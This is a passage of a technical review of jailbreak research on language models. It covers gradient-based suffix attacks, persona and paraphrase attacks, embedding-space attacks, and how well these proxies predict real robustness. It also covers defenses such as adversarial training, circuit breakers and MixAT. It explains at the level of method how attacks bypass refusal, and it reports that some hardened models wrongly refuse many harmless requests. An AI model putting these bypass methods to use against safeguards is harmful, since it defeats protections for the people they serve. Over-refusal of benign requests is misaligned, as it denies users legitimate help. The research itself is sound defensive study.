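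Cakar and colleagues also introduced Soft-GCG, a continuous relaxation much like GBDA. It gradually lowers the temperature during the search, then chooses the highest-scoring token at each position. A run on Llama 2 took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, a speedup the researchers report as 33-fold. Soft-GCG also had a higher success rate, but they measured this only by phrase matching and generated only one suffix per configuration in the main runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Soft-GCG obtains harmful answers as often as GCG.

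On Google's Gemma 3 models, Soft-GCG's measured success fell from 100% at 270 million parameters to 58% at 1 billion, 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. The smallest model had become incoherent, and phrase matching counted this as success. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more directions, which would fit with bigger Qwen models having larger refusal cones. The drop could also be due to better safety training in the larger models, or to using too few optimization steps (500).

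### Is safety a thin boundary around familiar phrasings?

Safety training may produce refusals that an unfamiliar wording or a small perturbation can bypass. This explanation combines two claims, that refusal depends on very little inside the model and that it covers only familiar wordings of harmful requests.

Good causal evidence supports the first claim in open models. Removing one direction turns refusal off, and blocking one attention path restores it under GCG. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that deleting the marker that closes the user's turn may stop a model from refusing a request. But refusal isn't necessarily easy to turn off just because one direction controls it. Harmful requests could lie so far along that direction that only a large change would work.

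The second claim is only partly right. Chua and colleagues' training experiments on Llama 3.1 8B provide a test. They fine-tuned the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and on ordinary harmless conversations. They also tried their own method, HARC, which uses the same data but trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. The DeepInception attack uses nested fictional scenes.

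| Attack | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| PAP | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepInception | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| CodeAttack | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |

Learning to refuse carried over well beyond familiar phrasings to persuasive and fictional wording, but not to requests disguised as code, as mismatched generalization would predict. Combining HARC with training on pairs of better and worse answers narrowed this gap, lowering CodeAttack's success rate to 6% on this model and 19% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

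Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as HARC against PAIR and PAP, so these results don't prove that HARC resists those attacks because it links the two signals. HARC had a clearer advantage on harmless requests. In one test, the model wrongly refused 3.5% of them with HARC, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed against HARC, and training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it.

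Persona templates don't fit the idea of a boundary around phrasings, because the model still registers the request as harmful. This harmfulness signal also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. A detector based on the signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of successful persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The weak point for these attacks seems to be the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which fits competing objectives better than a failure to recognize new wording.

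People and attacker models can therefore succeed by making a request look harmless, as PAIR does, or by giving the model a reason to answer anyway, as a persona template does. Standard GCG rewards a suffix only for making a chosen opening sentence more likely, so it may settle on one that captures attention without getting a useful answer. This explanation for the gap is plausible, but no experiment here compares the internal effects of a person's best attack and a well-tuned gradient attack on the same requests.

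Much of the more detailed evidence is correlational, including the clusters of jailbreaks, the probes' poor transfer and the link between a suffix's dominance and how many requests it works on. It also comes mostly from small models. Ben-Tov and colleagues did most of their work on a model with 2 billion parameters, and Cakar and colleagues tested suppression of the refusal direction only on Llama 2, released in 2023. Chua and colleagues found that HARC also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but nobody in these studies examined the activations of a closed frontier model.

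## Whether embedding-space attacks predict real robustness

The embedding-space attack by Schwinn and colleagues needs far less computation than GCG. Testing models would take much less computation if resistance to this attack also meant resistance to attacks in text, and there is a simple argument that it should.

A text of $n$ tokens reaches the model as $n$ embeddings, which together form one point in the space of all possible sets of $n$ vectors. Let $E(v)$ be the embedding of token $v$ and $d$ the number of values in each embedding. Then

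$$\min_{\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_n\in\mathbb{R}^d}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_n)\;\le\;\min_{v_1,\dots,v_n}\mathcal{L}\big(E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)\big)$$

because the left side covers every set of vectors and the right side only those that spell out a text. The best possible embedding attack is therefore at least as strong as the best text of the same length in the same position. If no 20 vectors after a request could make a model give a harmful answer, no 20-token suffix could either, whether GCG or a person wrote it.

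The converse is false, because a model can resist every possible text and still fail the embedding test. In the earlier model with two tokens at $-1$ and $+1$, suppose an attack succeeds when the loss is below 0.5. An embedding at 0 has a loss of 0 and succeeds, but both real tokens have a loss of 1 and fail.

The argument also covers only one kind of text attack at a time. Resistance to 20 added vectors doesn't show that a model would resist a 555-token persona template or a reworded request. In a conversation, the model's replies separate the attacker's messages, so the test would need free vectors in each message. The inequality also applies to the true minimum, which gradient descent may miss, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe.

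In practice, models fail this test badly. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far a vector could move, and their attack succeeded on essentially every request for every model they tested. When they optimized one set of vectors on half of the requests, those vectors worked on close to 100% of the other half at some point during the run. Because every model failed, the test can't rank them. Llama 2 and Vicuna both failed, for example, although GCG succeeds about twice as often on Vicuna as on Llama 2 in HarmBench.

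The effort an attack requires may be more informative. When Schwinn and colleagues judged only the first answer that began with the target sentence, Llama 2 did clearly better than the other models, as it also does against GCG.

An unlimited attack optimized for one request might also force a particular answer without drawing on anything the model knows, since twenty vectors for Llama 2 contain 81,920 adjustable numbers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, avoid this problem by optimizing every attack to work on any prompt. Schwinn's attacks worked on new requests, which suggests that forcing particular answers wasn't the main reason they succeeded.

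### How much text a small perturbation covers

Limiting how far the vectors can move gives models a chance of passing. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use such a limit in continuous adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse even when its input embeddings are perturbed to make it comply. Their attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, subject to

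$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon$$

so each embedding can move anywhere inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. They set the radius as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. It was 0.05 for Llama 2 and Mistral and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3 the main text gives 0.1, but the appendix lists values from 0.05 to 0.3 depending on the training method.

The distances between tokens determine whether a ball of this size contains any other text. *LLaCO*, a 2026 paper on generating text by gradually removing noise from embeddings, sampled 4,096 tokens from each of eight existing models and found each token's nearest neighbor, the other token with the highest cosine similarity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median similarity to the nearest neighbor was 0.32, and the 99th percentile was 0.68.

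These similarities give a minimum distance. If an embedding $\mathbf{a}$ has a cosine similarity of $c\ge 0$ to another embedding $\mathbf{b}$, then

$$\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|\ge\|\mathbf{a}\|\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

however long $\mathbf{b}$ is. For the median token of Llama 3.1, the nearest other token is at least 0.95 of the token's own length away, and at the 99th percentile it is at least 0.73 away. Even in Moonlight, the model with the most tightly packed tokens at that percentile, the minimum is 0.59. The largest radius in Xhonneux's experiments was 0.3.

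For almost any request, then, the only text inside the ball is the request itself. Replacing one word with a synonym gives a point far outside the ball, and adding or removing a token changes $n$, so the result is in a different space. A few near-duplicate tokens or unusually short embeddings may be exceptions. *LLaCO* didn't measure the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably holds for those models too.

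A larger ball wouldn't solve the problem. If all embeddings had the same length, the distance between two of them would be $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. The table applies this formula to the similarities in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Radius, in embedding lengths | Other tokens inside, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.007 |
| 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 1.18 | 1.8 |
| 1.48 | Over 99.8% of the vocabulary |

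Increasing the ball's radius by a quarter takes it from containing about two other tokens to nearly all of them. No radius would include a word's synonyms and exclude unrelated words. The ball contains an enormous range of vectors that match no text long before it is large enough to reach the first synonym.

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a practical version of this problem while chatting with adversarially trained models. The models refused requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, but answered the same requests when they were phrased as polite questions.

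If training inside such a ball protects a model against text attacks, the containment argument can't explain why. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) instead attributes the protection to what the model learns from the perturbations. For a simplified, linear language model, it derives a bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and the bound falls as the radius used in training grows. A theorem about a linear model can only suggest that real models learn the same thing.

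### Ranking models

An embedding attack can still be a useful proxy if models that resist it also tend to resist text attacks. To rank models or choose the best checkpoint from a training run, researchers only need the proxy to put them in the right order. Certifying that a model is safe requires an accurate estimate of its absolute risk, which is much harder to establish.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of ranking in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They attacked 33 open models with 300 harmful requests and pooled the prompts from six attacks.

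| Attack | Prompts per request |
|---|---|
| GCG | 250 |
| AmpleGCG, a model trained to write suffixes like GCG's | 200 |
| Human templates | 112 |
| AutoDAN | 100 |
| BEAST | 40 |
| PAIR | 25 |

That makes 727 prompts per request and over 7 million attempts in total. These include intermediate prompts that GCG would normally discard. A request counted as broken if at least one of the 727 prompts worked according to both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3.

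They compared this pool with three proxies that take little compute: an embedding-space attack, prefilling, and the plain request with no attack. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Some companies allow this for hosted models, so it isn't limited to people with the weights.

For each proxy, the researchers calculated how well its success rates predicted the pool's. The linear (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation does the same for the models' ranks, so it depends only on order. Kendall's $\tau$ also concerns order and is easier to interpret, because without ties a proxy puts a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of models in the right order. Across model families, the results were:

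| Proxy | Spearman | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.94 | 0.83 | 91.5% | 1 |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | 86.5% | 5 |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | 80.5% | 1 |

The paper gives the values for the plain request explicitly. The 0.90 probably belongs to the embedding attack and the 0.79 to prefilling, because the paper concludes that prefilling was generally the worst of the three. The highest linear correlation, 0.87, presumably also belongs to the embedding attack, since plain requests gave a poor linear fit. If so, the 0.87 and 0.94 in the abstract describe two different proxies. For the workshop version, Beyer and colleagues give 0.86 and 0.97 instead, so differences of a few hundredths are not very meaningful.

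The full pool took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, a data-center GPU, or about six days for all 300 requests on one model. The embedding attack would take 25 minutes, and plain requests would take 5 minutes.

The pool's success rates are probably too high for some models because each request had many chances for a judging error. If the two judges together wrongly counted one failed attack in 1,000 as a success, and the errors were independent, a model that resisted all 727 prompts would still be counted as broken on 52% of requests. Requiring two judges to agree makes such errors rarer, but nobody knows how rare. The ranking is less affected than the absolute rates if the judges make similar errors on every model.

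The 33 models are also less varied than they may appear. Beyer and colleagues list 24 published models, many of them versions of Llama or Mistral, and made the other nine by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B. All are much smaller than frontier models. The paper describes them as having fewer than 10 billion parameters, though the list includes Mistral Nemo and Phi-4, which have 12 and 14 billion.

### Why plain requests predict so well

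Plain requests gave the best ranking of the models, which weakens the case for embedding-space attacks as a proxy for real robustness. A plain request uses no gradient and consists only of real text, so its result does not depend on the geometry of the embeddings.

Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the pool broke almost every time. The linear fit is poor because models with widely different results under attack all have success rates near zero on plain requests. The small differences between these rates still put the models in nearly the right order, if there are enough requests to measure them. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, a test of 50 requests has a 61% chance of finding no failures, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. This fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that the embedding attack ranked models better with fewer than 50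 requests, while plain requests ranked them better with more.

A little of the agreement may arise because a model that answers a plain request will probably also answer at least one of 727 disguised versions of it. But plain requests succeed less than 5% of the time, so this can't account for much of the pool's success on the more robust models.

More likely, all of these tests partly measure how strong a model's safety training is overall. A model with little safety training complies more often when asked plainly, is easier to manipulate with perturbed embeddings, and has more templates and suffixes that work on it. The embedding attack could then predict text attacks well without measuring anything specific about how the model responds to vectors between tokens.

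To show that it adds something, one would have to check whether it still predicts the pool's results after accounting for plain requests. If $E$ is the embedding attack, $D$ the plain request and $P$ the pool, the partial correlation is

$$r_{EP\cdot D}=\frac{r_{EP}-r_{ED}\,r_{DP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ED}^2)(1-r_{DP}^2)}}$$

The rank correlations are $r_{EP} = 0.90$ and $r_{DP} = 0.94$. The partial correlation depends heavily on $r_{ED}$, the correlation between the two proxies, which Beyer and colleagues don't report. If $r_{ED}$ is 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.72 and the embedding attack adds a lot. If $r_{ED}$ is 0.95, the partial correlation is only 0.07.

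A limited embedding attack on the request's own tokens is also closely related to a plain request, because the two are identical when the radius is zero. With an unlimited radius, every model fails. A useful proxy needs a radius between these extremes. Beyer and colleagues don't state the radius they used, so it's hard to tell how much their result depends on it.

Che and colleagues provide more evidence for a shared factor. They tried 11 attacks on each of 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They made 64 of these themselves, using eight unlearning methods at different strengths. Five of the attacks used text, and six changed the model's weights or internal values. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how much knowledge the attacks recovered. For jailbreaks the figure was 96%, but with only nine models, a few factors would explain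 most of the variation almost regardless of the cause.

Embedding attacks correlated with the best text attack across the 65 unlearned models. The researchers then tried a text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had no access to, which better imitates an unexpected attack. Correlations with this attack were weaker. Pruning (deleting some of the model's weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text still correlated clearly with it, but the researchers don't report a clear correlation for embedding attacks. On the nine models tested for jailbreaks, they found no clear evidence of a reliable link between tampering and text attacks, which isn't surprising with so few models. All 65 unlearned models also come from one base model, and most are checkpoints of the same few training runs.

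A general factor should predict poorly when a defender has prepared for one particular attack. For example, R2D2 nearly always resists GCG, but TAP succeeds against it 61% of the time. An embedding proxy could fail in the same way on a model trained against embedding attacks, and Beyer's list includes several such models. Plain requests have a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model to refuse the wording of a standard benchmark.

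### The missing human attackers

About two thirds of Beyer's prompts came from token searches or from a model that imitates them. The 112 human templates were fixed texts, PAIR supplied only 25 prompts, and nobody held a conversation with the models. The correlations therefore show how well a test that takes little compute predicts the result of an automated test that takes more.

In their red-teaming study, Li and colleagues ran both human and automated attacks themselves on three defended models. The models ranked in the same order under both, so a proxy for automated attacks would have ranked them correctly. But someone who took the automated success rate as the real risk would have been wrong by as much as 65 percentage points. Three models are also too few to show that the order usually holds. It did not hold for CYGNET, which people broke more often than the circuit-breaker model even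 though it had the lowest reported automated success rate.

Che and colleagues found more encouraging evidence when they compared their single-turn tampering attacks with Cascade, a proprietary automated multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The results of the two attacks correlated well across the nine jailbreak models. This suggests that a multi-turn format alone doesn't necessarily make single-turn tests useless for ranking models. It is still unclear whether the same is true when a person changes strategy during a conversation.

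### Choosing a training checkpoint

A developer has to decide when to stop safety training, and running a full set of attacks on every checkpoint takes too many resources. Predicting robustness with a proxy is easier here because the checkpoints are all versions of one model.

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the embedding attack's loss during training and GCG's loss afterwards, and conclude that continuous attacks can be a reliable proxy. However, these figures imply that the correlation was calculated from only four models. With four points, the p-value of a correlation $r$ is $1-|r|$, so a correlation of 0.9925 gives 0.0075. All four models were variants of Gemma trained by the same method, and GCG's loss is itself only a proxy for harmful answers.

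Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for between 1 and 300 steps, and all three proxies closely followed the pool's success rate as training progressed. Plain requests again gave the best ranking. All three proxies also correlated strongly with the pool's success rate across four checkpoints from continuous adversarial training.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. When a model becomes steadily harder to attack during training, any other quantity that changes steadily, such as the number of training steps, will also rank the checkpoints well. A proxy is most useful for detecting when robustness stops improving or gets worse, so a test of the proxy needs to include such cases.

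Using the same attack to train a model and to choose its checkpoint is also risky. The proxy score may keep improving because the model is learning to resist that attack in particular. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing checkpoints with a proxy not used in training. The developer also has to test the model on harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything resists every attack. Some of the settings that Xhonneux and colleagues tried on Gemma made the model highly robust but useless.

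Tests that need little compute have an advantage because developers can run them on more requests. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 requests to measure success under GCG because the attack is slow. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 8 percentage points with 40 requests and 3 points with 300. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare defenses fairly. Developers may therefore choose a better checkpoint by measuring a slightly worse proxy on many requests than by running a strong attack on a few.

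### Certifying safety

A correlation, however high, can't certify that a model is safe. The safest of 33 models may still have a prompt that breaks it, and an attacker needs only one. Certification would require a proof that covers every point in a region containing the texts attackers might use.

Researchers can prove such guarantees for very small regions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and lets each value in an embedding change by up to 0.001. The closest pair of tokens in the model's vocabulary differs by 0.030 on the same measure, 30 times the permitted change. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees cover continuous perturbations, not word substitutions.

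*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measured the distances between words and their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. Its certified radius for a toy classifier was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. The paper treats this comparison as a rough guide, because the distance between two isolated words doesn't show how hard it is to attack a whole text.

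When a certified region contains only one text, the certificate gives no extra protection against an attacker who can only type, because running the model once on that text would show whether its answer is harmful. To cover everything an attacker might type, a developer would need a separate certificate for every possible text, including each of the $10^{100}$ possible suffixes.

Failing an embedding-space test is also weak evidence that a model is vulnerable to text attacks. Gu, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, found that safety-trained models can give unsafe answers after minor changes to their internal activations. This shows a weakness inside the model, but a prompt may not be able to produce the same changes.

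A more modest goal is a conservative estimate, which Che and colleagues compare to designing a building for several times its expected load. Fine-tuning served this purpose best, ahead of embedding perturbation. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or exceeded the best text attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and the UK institute's attack on 60.

The five exceptions show that the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit. It can also greatly overstate how vulnerable a model is to text attacks. One of the unlearned models answered 26% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly, about the same as guessing. The best text attack raised this only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Another unlearned model reached 38% under text attacks and 71% under tampering. The tampering results show that the training had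 suppressed the knowledge without removing it, but they hardly distinguish the two models, which differed by ten percentage points under text attacks.

A successful embedding attack on a model with public weights is direct evidence of a risk, because anyone who downloads the model can perturb its embeddings or fine-tune it. For models that attackers can reach only through text, embedding attacks are useful only if they predict robustness to text attacks. The evidence supports using them for rough rankings, but they have not yet predicted robustness better than plain requests do.

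## Training models to resist embedding-space attacks

Models that resist embedding-space attacks can also resist text attacks simply because they have had more safety training. A stricter test of the link is to train a model only against perturbed embeddings. If the model then resists text attacks that were not in its training, robustness to embedding-space attacks must help against text attacks.

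Continuous adversarial training, as Xhonneux and colleagues set it up, is a min-max problem. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$. The attacker moves first and looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize a weighted version of

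$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term rewards refusing under attack, and the second penalizes the harmful answer. The third keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary conversations, with requests $x_u$ and answers $y_u$. The attacker runs a new search of ten gradient steps for every batch, because old perturbations may stop working once the weights change.

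The second term has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The model can therefore keep lowering its loss by making a single harmful answer less and less likely. Models that went too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cutoff, beyond which making the answer even less likely barely lowers the loss, and used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example.

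They also tried a version that needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original self, $p_0$, through

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimizes $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. With $\beta=0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2, so the refusal should gain a factor of about 7.4 on the harmful answer. Overshooting costs as much as falling short, so the model has no reason to drive the harmful answer's probability to zero.

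The perturbations clearly matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B with this second loss, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points with perturbations from a single gradient step, but by only 2.5 points without perturbations. The training included no suffixes, so at least some protection carries over from embeddings to text.

R2D2 solves nearly the same problem but uses real GCG suffixes instead of $\delta$, which makes training much slower. Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million passes through the model for R2D2 and 234,000 for continuous training. The difference in GPU time is smaller, because a GPU can run many passes in parallel. *MIXAT* (2025), which compares several of these defenses, lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for continuous training.

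R2D2 also refuses too much. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, and even refused to tell a story. A version of Zephyr trained against embedding-space attacks answered 99% of them. The gap was much smaller on 5,700 exam questions, where that model refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the model instead of the embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so attacking them may reach whatever produces the harmful behavior and not just one wording of the request. If $f$ computes the activations at some layer and $g$ turns them into an answer, the model normally computes $g(f(x))$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$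 to the activations, so the model computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$ instead. The rest of the min-max problem stays the same.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit on $\delta$ for each layer. The table gives success rates in percent on Llama 3 8B. Refusal training uses the same kind of data without any perturbations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
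|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

Unlike in the Gemma experiment, plain refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against GCG here. It didn't help against PAIR, where only the model trained with perturbations did better than the original. These low attack success rates are uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their judge reported were false positives.

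They also jailbroke the finished model by hand, by presenting a request as a school question about history. The professional red-teamers in Li's study later jailbroke a Llama 3 model that had undergone latent adversarial training on 75% of requests.

### Circuit breakers and a stronger embedding attack

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) instead uses representation rerouting, which involves no attacker during training. On harmful text, training pushes the model's activations away from the directions they had in the original model, so that its output becomes incoherent when it starts to write something harmful. On ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to the original ones.

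The original evaluation included an embedding-space attack with no limit on the perturbation, and reported success rates of only 15.7% on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious, since unlimited continuous attacks in other fields nearly always succeed. They made three changes:

- They replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient descent, which is less sensitive to the step size.
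- They started the attack from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's, because the model had been producing the target sentence and then more x's.
- They generated an answer after every five steps, 20 in all, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful.

The first two changes raised success to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3, and the third raised both to 100%. Twenty answers give the judge 20 chances to count a failure as a success, but the researchers checked samples by hand and found more missed successes than false ones. The low rates in the original evaluation evidently came from a weak attack.

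The same attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so this result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than other defenses. An unlimited attack also drove the loss to zero on all of Xhonneux and colleagues' trained models, which were more robust only when the attack stayed within a small distance of the request. Nobody has yet trained a model that withstands an unlimited attack, so the argument that such a model would be safe from every suffix of the same length doesn't yet apply to any model.

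Circuit breakers stop most GCG suffixes, but the text-based reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against them every time.

### Suffixes, templates and rewording

*MIXAT* tests whether models hardened in embedding space also resist attackers who reword the request. It uses seven attacks on 40 HarmBench requests. The table shows success rates in percent on Llama 3 8B. In the "any" column, a request counts as broken if at least one attack worked. The last column is the share of requests the model refused in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

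| Training | GCG | Human templates | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Any | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.5 | 82.5 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 2.0 |
| Continuous | 7.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Latent, released model | 0 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 15.6 |
| MixAT | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 60.0 |
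| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 52.4 |

Continuous training greatly reduced the success of GCG and the human templates. It made no difference to PAIR or TAP, which adapt to the target's replies. The success rate of PAP, which doesn't adapt, fell by a third.

The model is therefore more vulnerable to an adaptive attacker who rewords requests than to hand-written text in general. A template usually surrounds a request with other text without changing its wording, so a model that has learned to refuse a certain kind of command can probably still recognize the command inside the template. PAIR and TAP, however, rewrite the command itself. This explanation fits Xhonneux and colleagues' observation that politely worded requests got through.

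The gap varies by defense. The released latent model was about as vulnerable to templates as to PAIR. The version the researchers trained themselves with the public code did much worse, so the method may be hard to reproduce. At least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests to that version.

Training only on PAP's paraphrases produced nearly the opposite weakness. The model resisted PAP almost completely and PAIR fairly well, but GCG still broke it about as often as the original Llama 3. On Zephyr the contrast is similar:

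| Training | GCG | Human templates | PAP | PAIR | Any | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.0 | 100 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 1.2 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Continuous, released model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 43.6 |

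R2D2 resisted every GCG suffix, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded on 65% of requests. PAIR's low success rate against R2D2 is misleading. HarmBench measured 48%, and Xhonneux and colleagues measured 60%. When *MIXAT* tested 40 harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench, PAIR succeeded on 87.5%. R2D2's training examples came from HarmBench's training set, so it may have learned to refuse the style of HarmBench's requests.

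### Perturbing the paraphrases

MixAT combines the two kinds of training by perturbing the embeddings of paraphrases. If $R(x)$ is the set of PAP's rewordings of a request, the attacker may use anything in

$$\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

In the standard version, about half of the batches use paraphrases and the rest use the original requests, all with perturbations. The ball of perturbations around each text is still too small to contain another wording, but the model now trains on many balls centered on quite different texts.

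MixAT did much better than either kind of training alone. PAP's score of zero is unsurprising because the model trained on PAP, but it didn't train on PAIR or TAP. The improvement also appeared on larger models. On Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, at least one attack worked on 82.5% of requests after continuous training and on 7.5% after MixAT.

Combining the perturbations and paraphrases in this way seems to matter. The researchers also trained Zephyr by alternating between perturbed requests and unperturbed paraphrases, in nine proportions. MixAT had the lower overall attack success rate in eight of the nine comparisons. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of generating them during training, raised the overall rate on Llama 3 from 25% to 52.5%.

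The study's best evidence that embedding perturbations help is in its appendix. One version of MixAT on Zephyr used paraphrases in every batch, so it differed from paraphrase-only training only in the added perturbations. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests with the perturbations and 55% without them, and the human templates succeeded on 10% and 57.5%. At least one attack worked on 12.5% of requests with the perturbations and 77.5% without them. The two models refused almost the same share of harmless XSTest requests, 6.4% and 6%, so the added protection didn't come from refusing more in general.

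On Llama 3, though, MixAT's robustness came with many false refusals. The model refused 60% of the requests in XSTest, a test meant to provoke such mistakes, compared with 15.6% after paraphrase-only training and 2% for the original model. Ordinary users wouldn't see these rates. Of 40 simpler harmless requests, the model refused 15% after MixAT, 35% after continuous training, and none after paraphrase-only training.

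Training Zephyr with MixAT costs an estimated $11, compared with $20 for continuous training and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training batches raised MixAT's cost to $80 but closed most of the remaining gap in robustness against GCG.

### How noisy the scores are

With only 40 requests, the difference between 67.5% and 70% for PAIR on Llama 3 is a single request, and a model with a true rate of 7% would still score zero about one time in 20.

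Results also vary between runs of the same attacks. *MIXAT* reports three runs against the same continuously trained Zephyr model, using the same requests each time. PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of them, and the overall success rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. The overall rate against MixAT's model stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%, so its lead over continuous training holds despite this variation. On 240 requests, PAIR's success rate against the continuously trained model was 21%, half the figure in the main table.

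The rate of false refusals also varies with the random seed. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, identical except for the seed, refused 12%, 26% and 37% of the XSTest requests.

Other groups' results make the 70% for PAIR look less typical. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* both report results for models that their own teams trained and tested. The table gives success rates in percent before and after continuous training.

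| Source | Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 17.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini | 25.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| *MIXAT* | Llama 3 8B | 47.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
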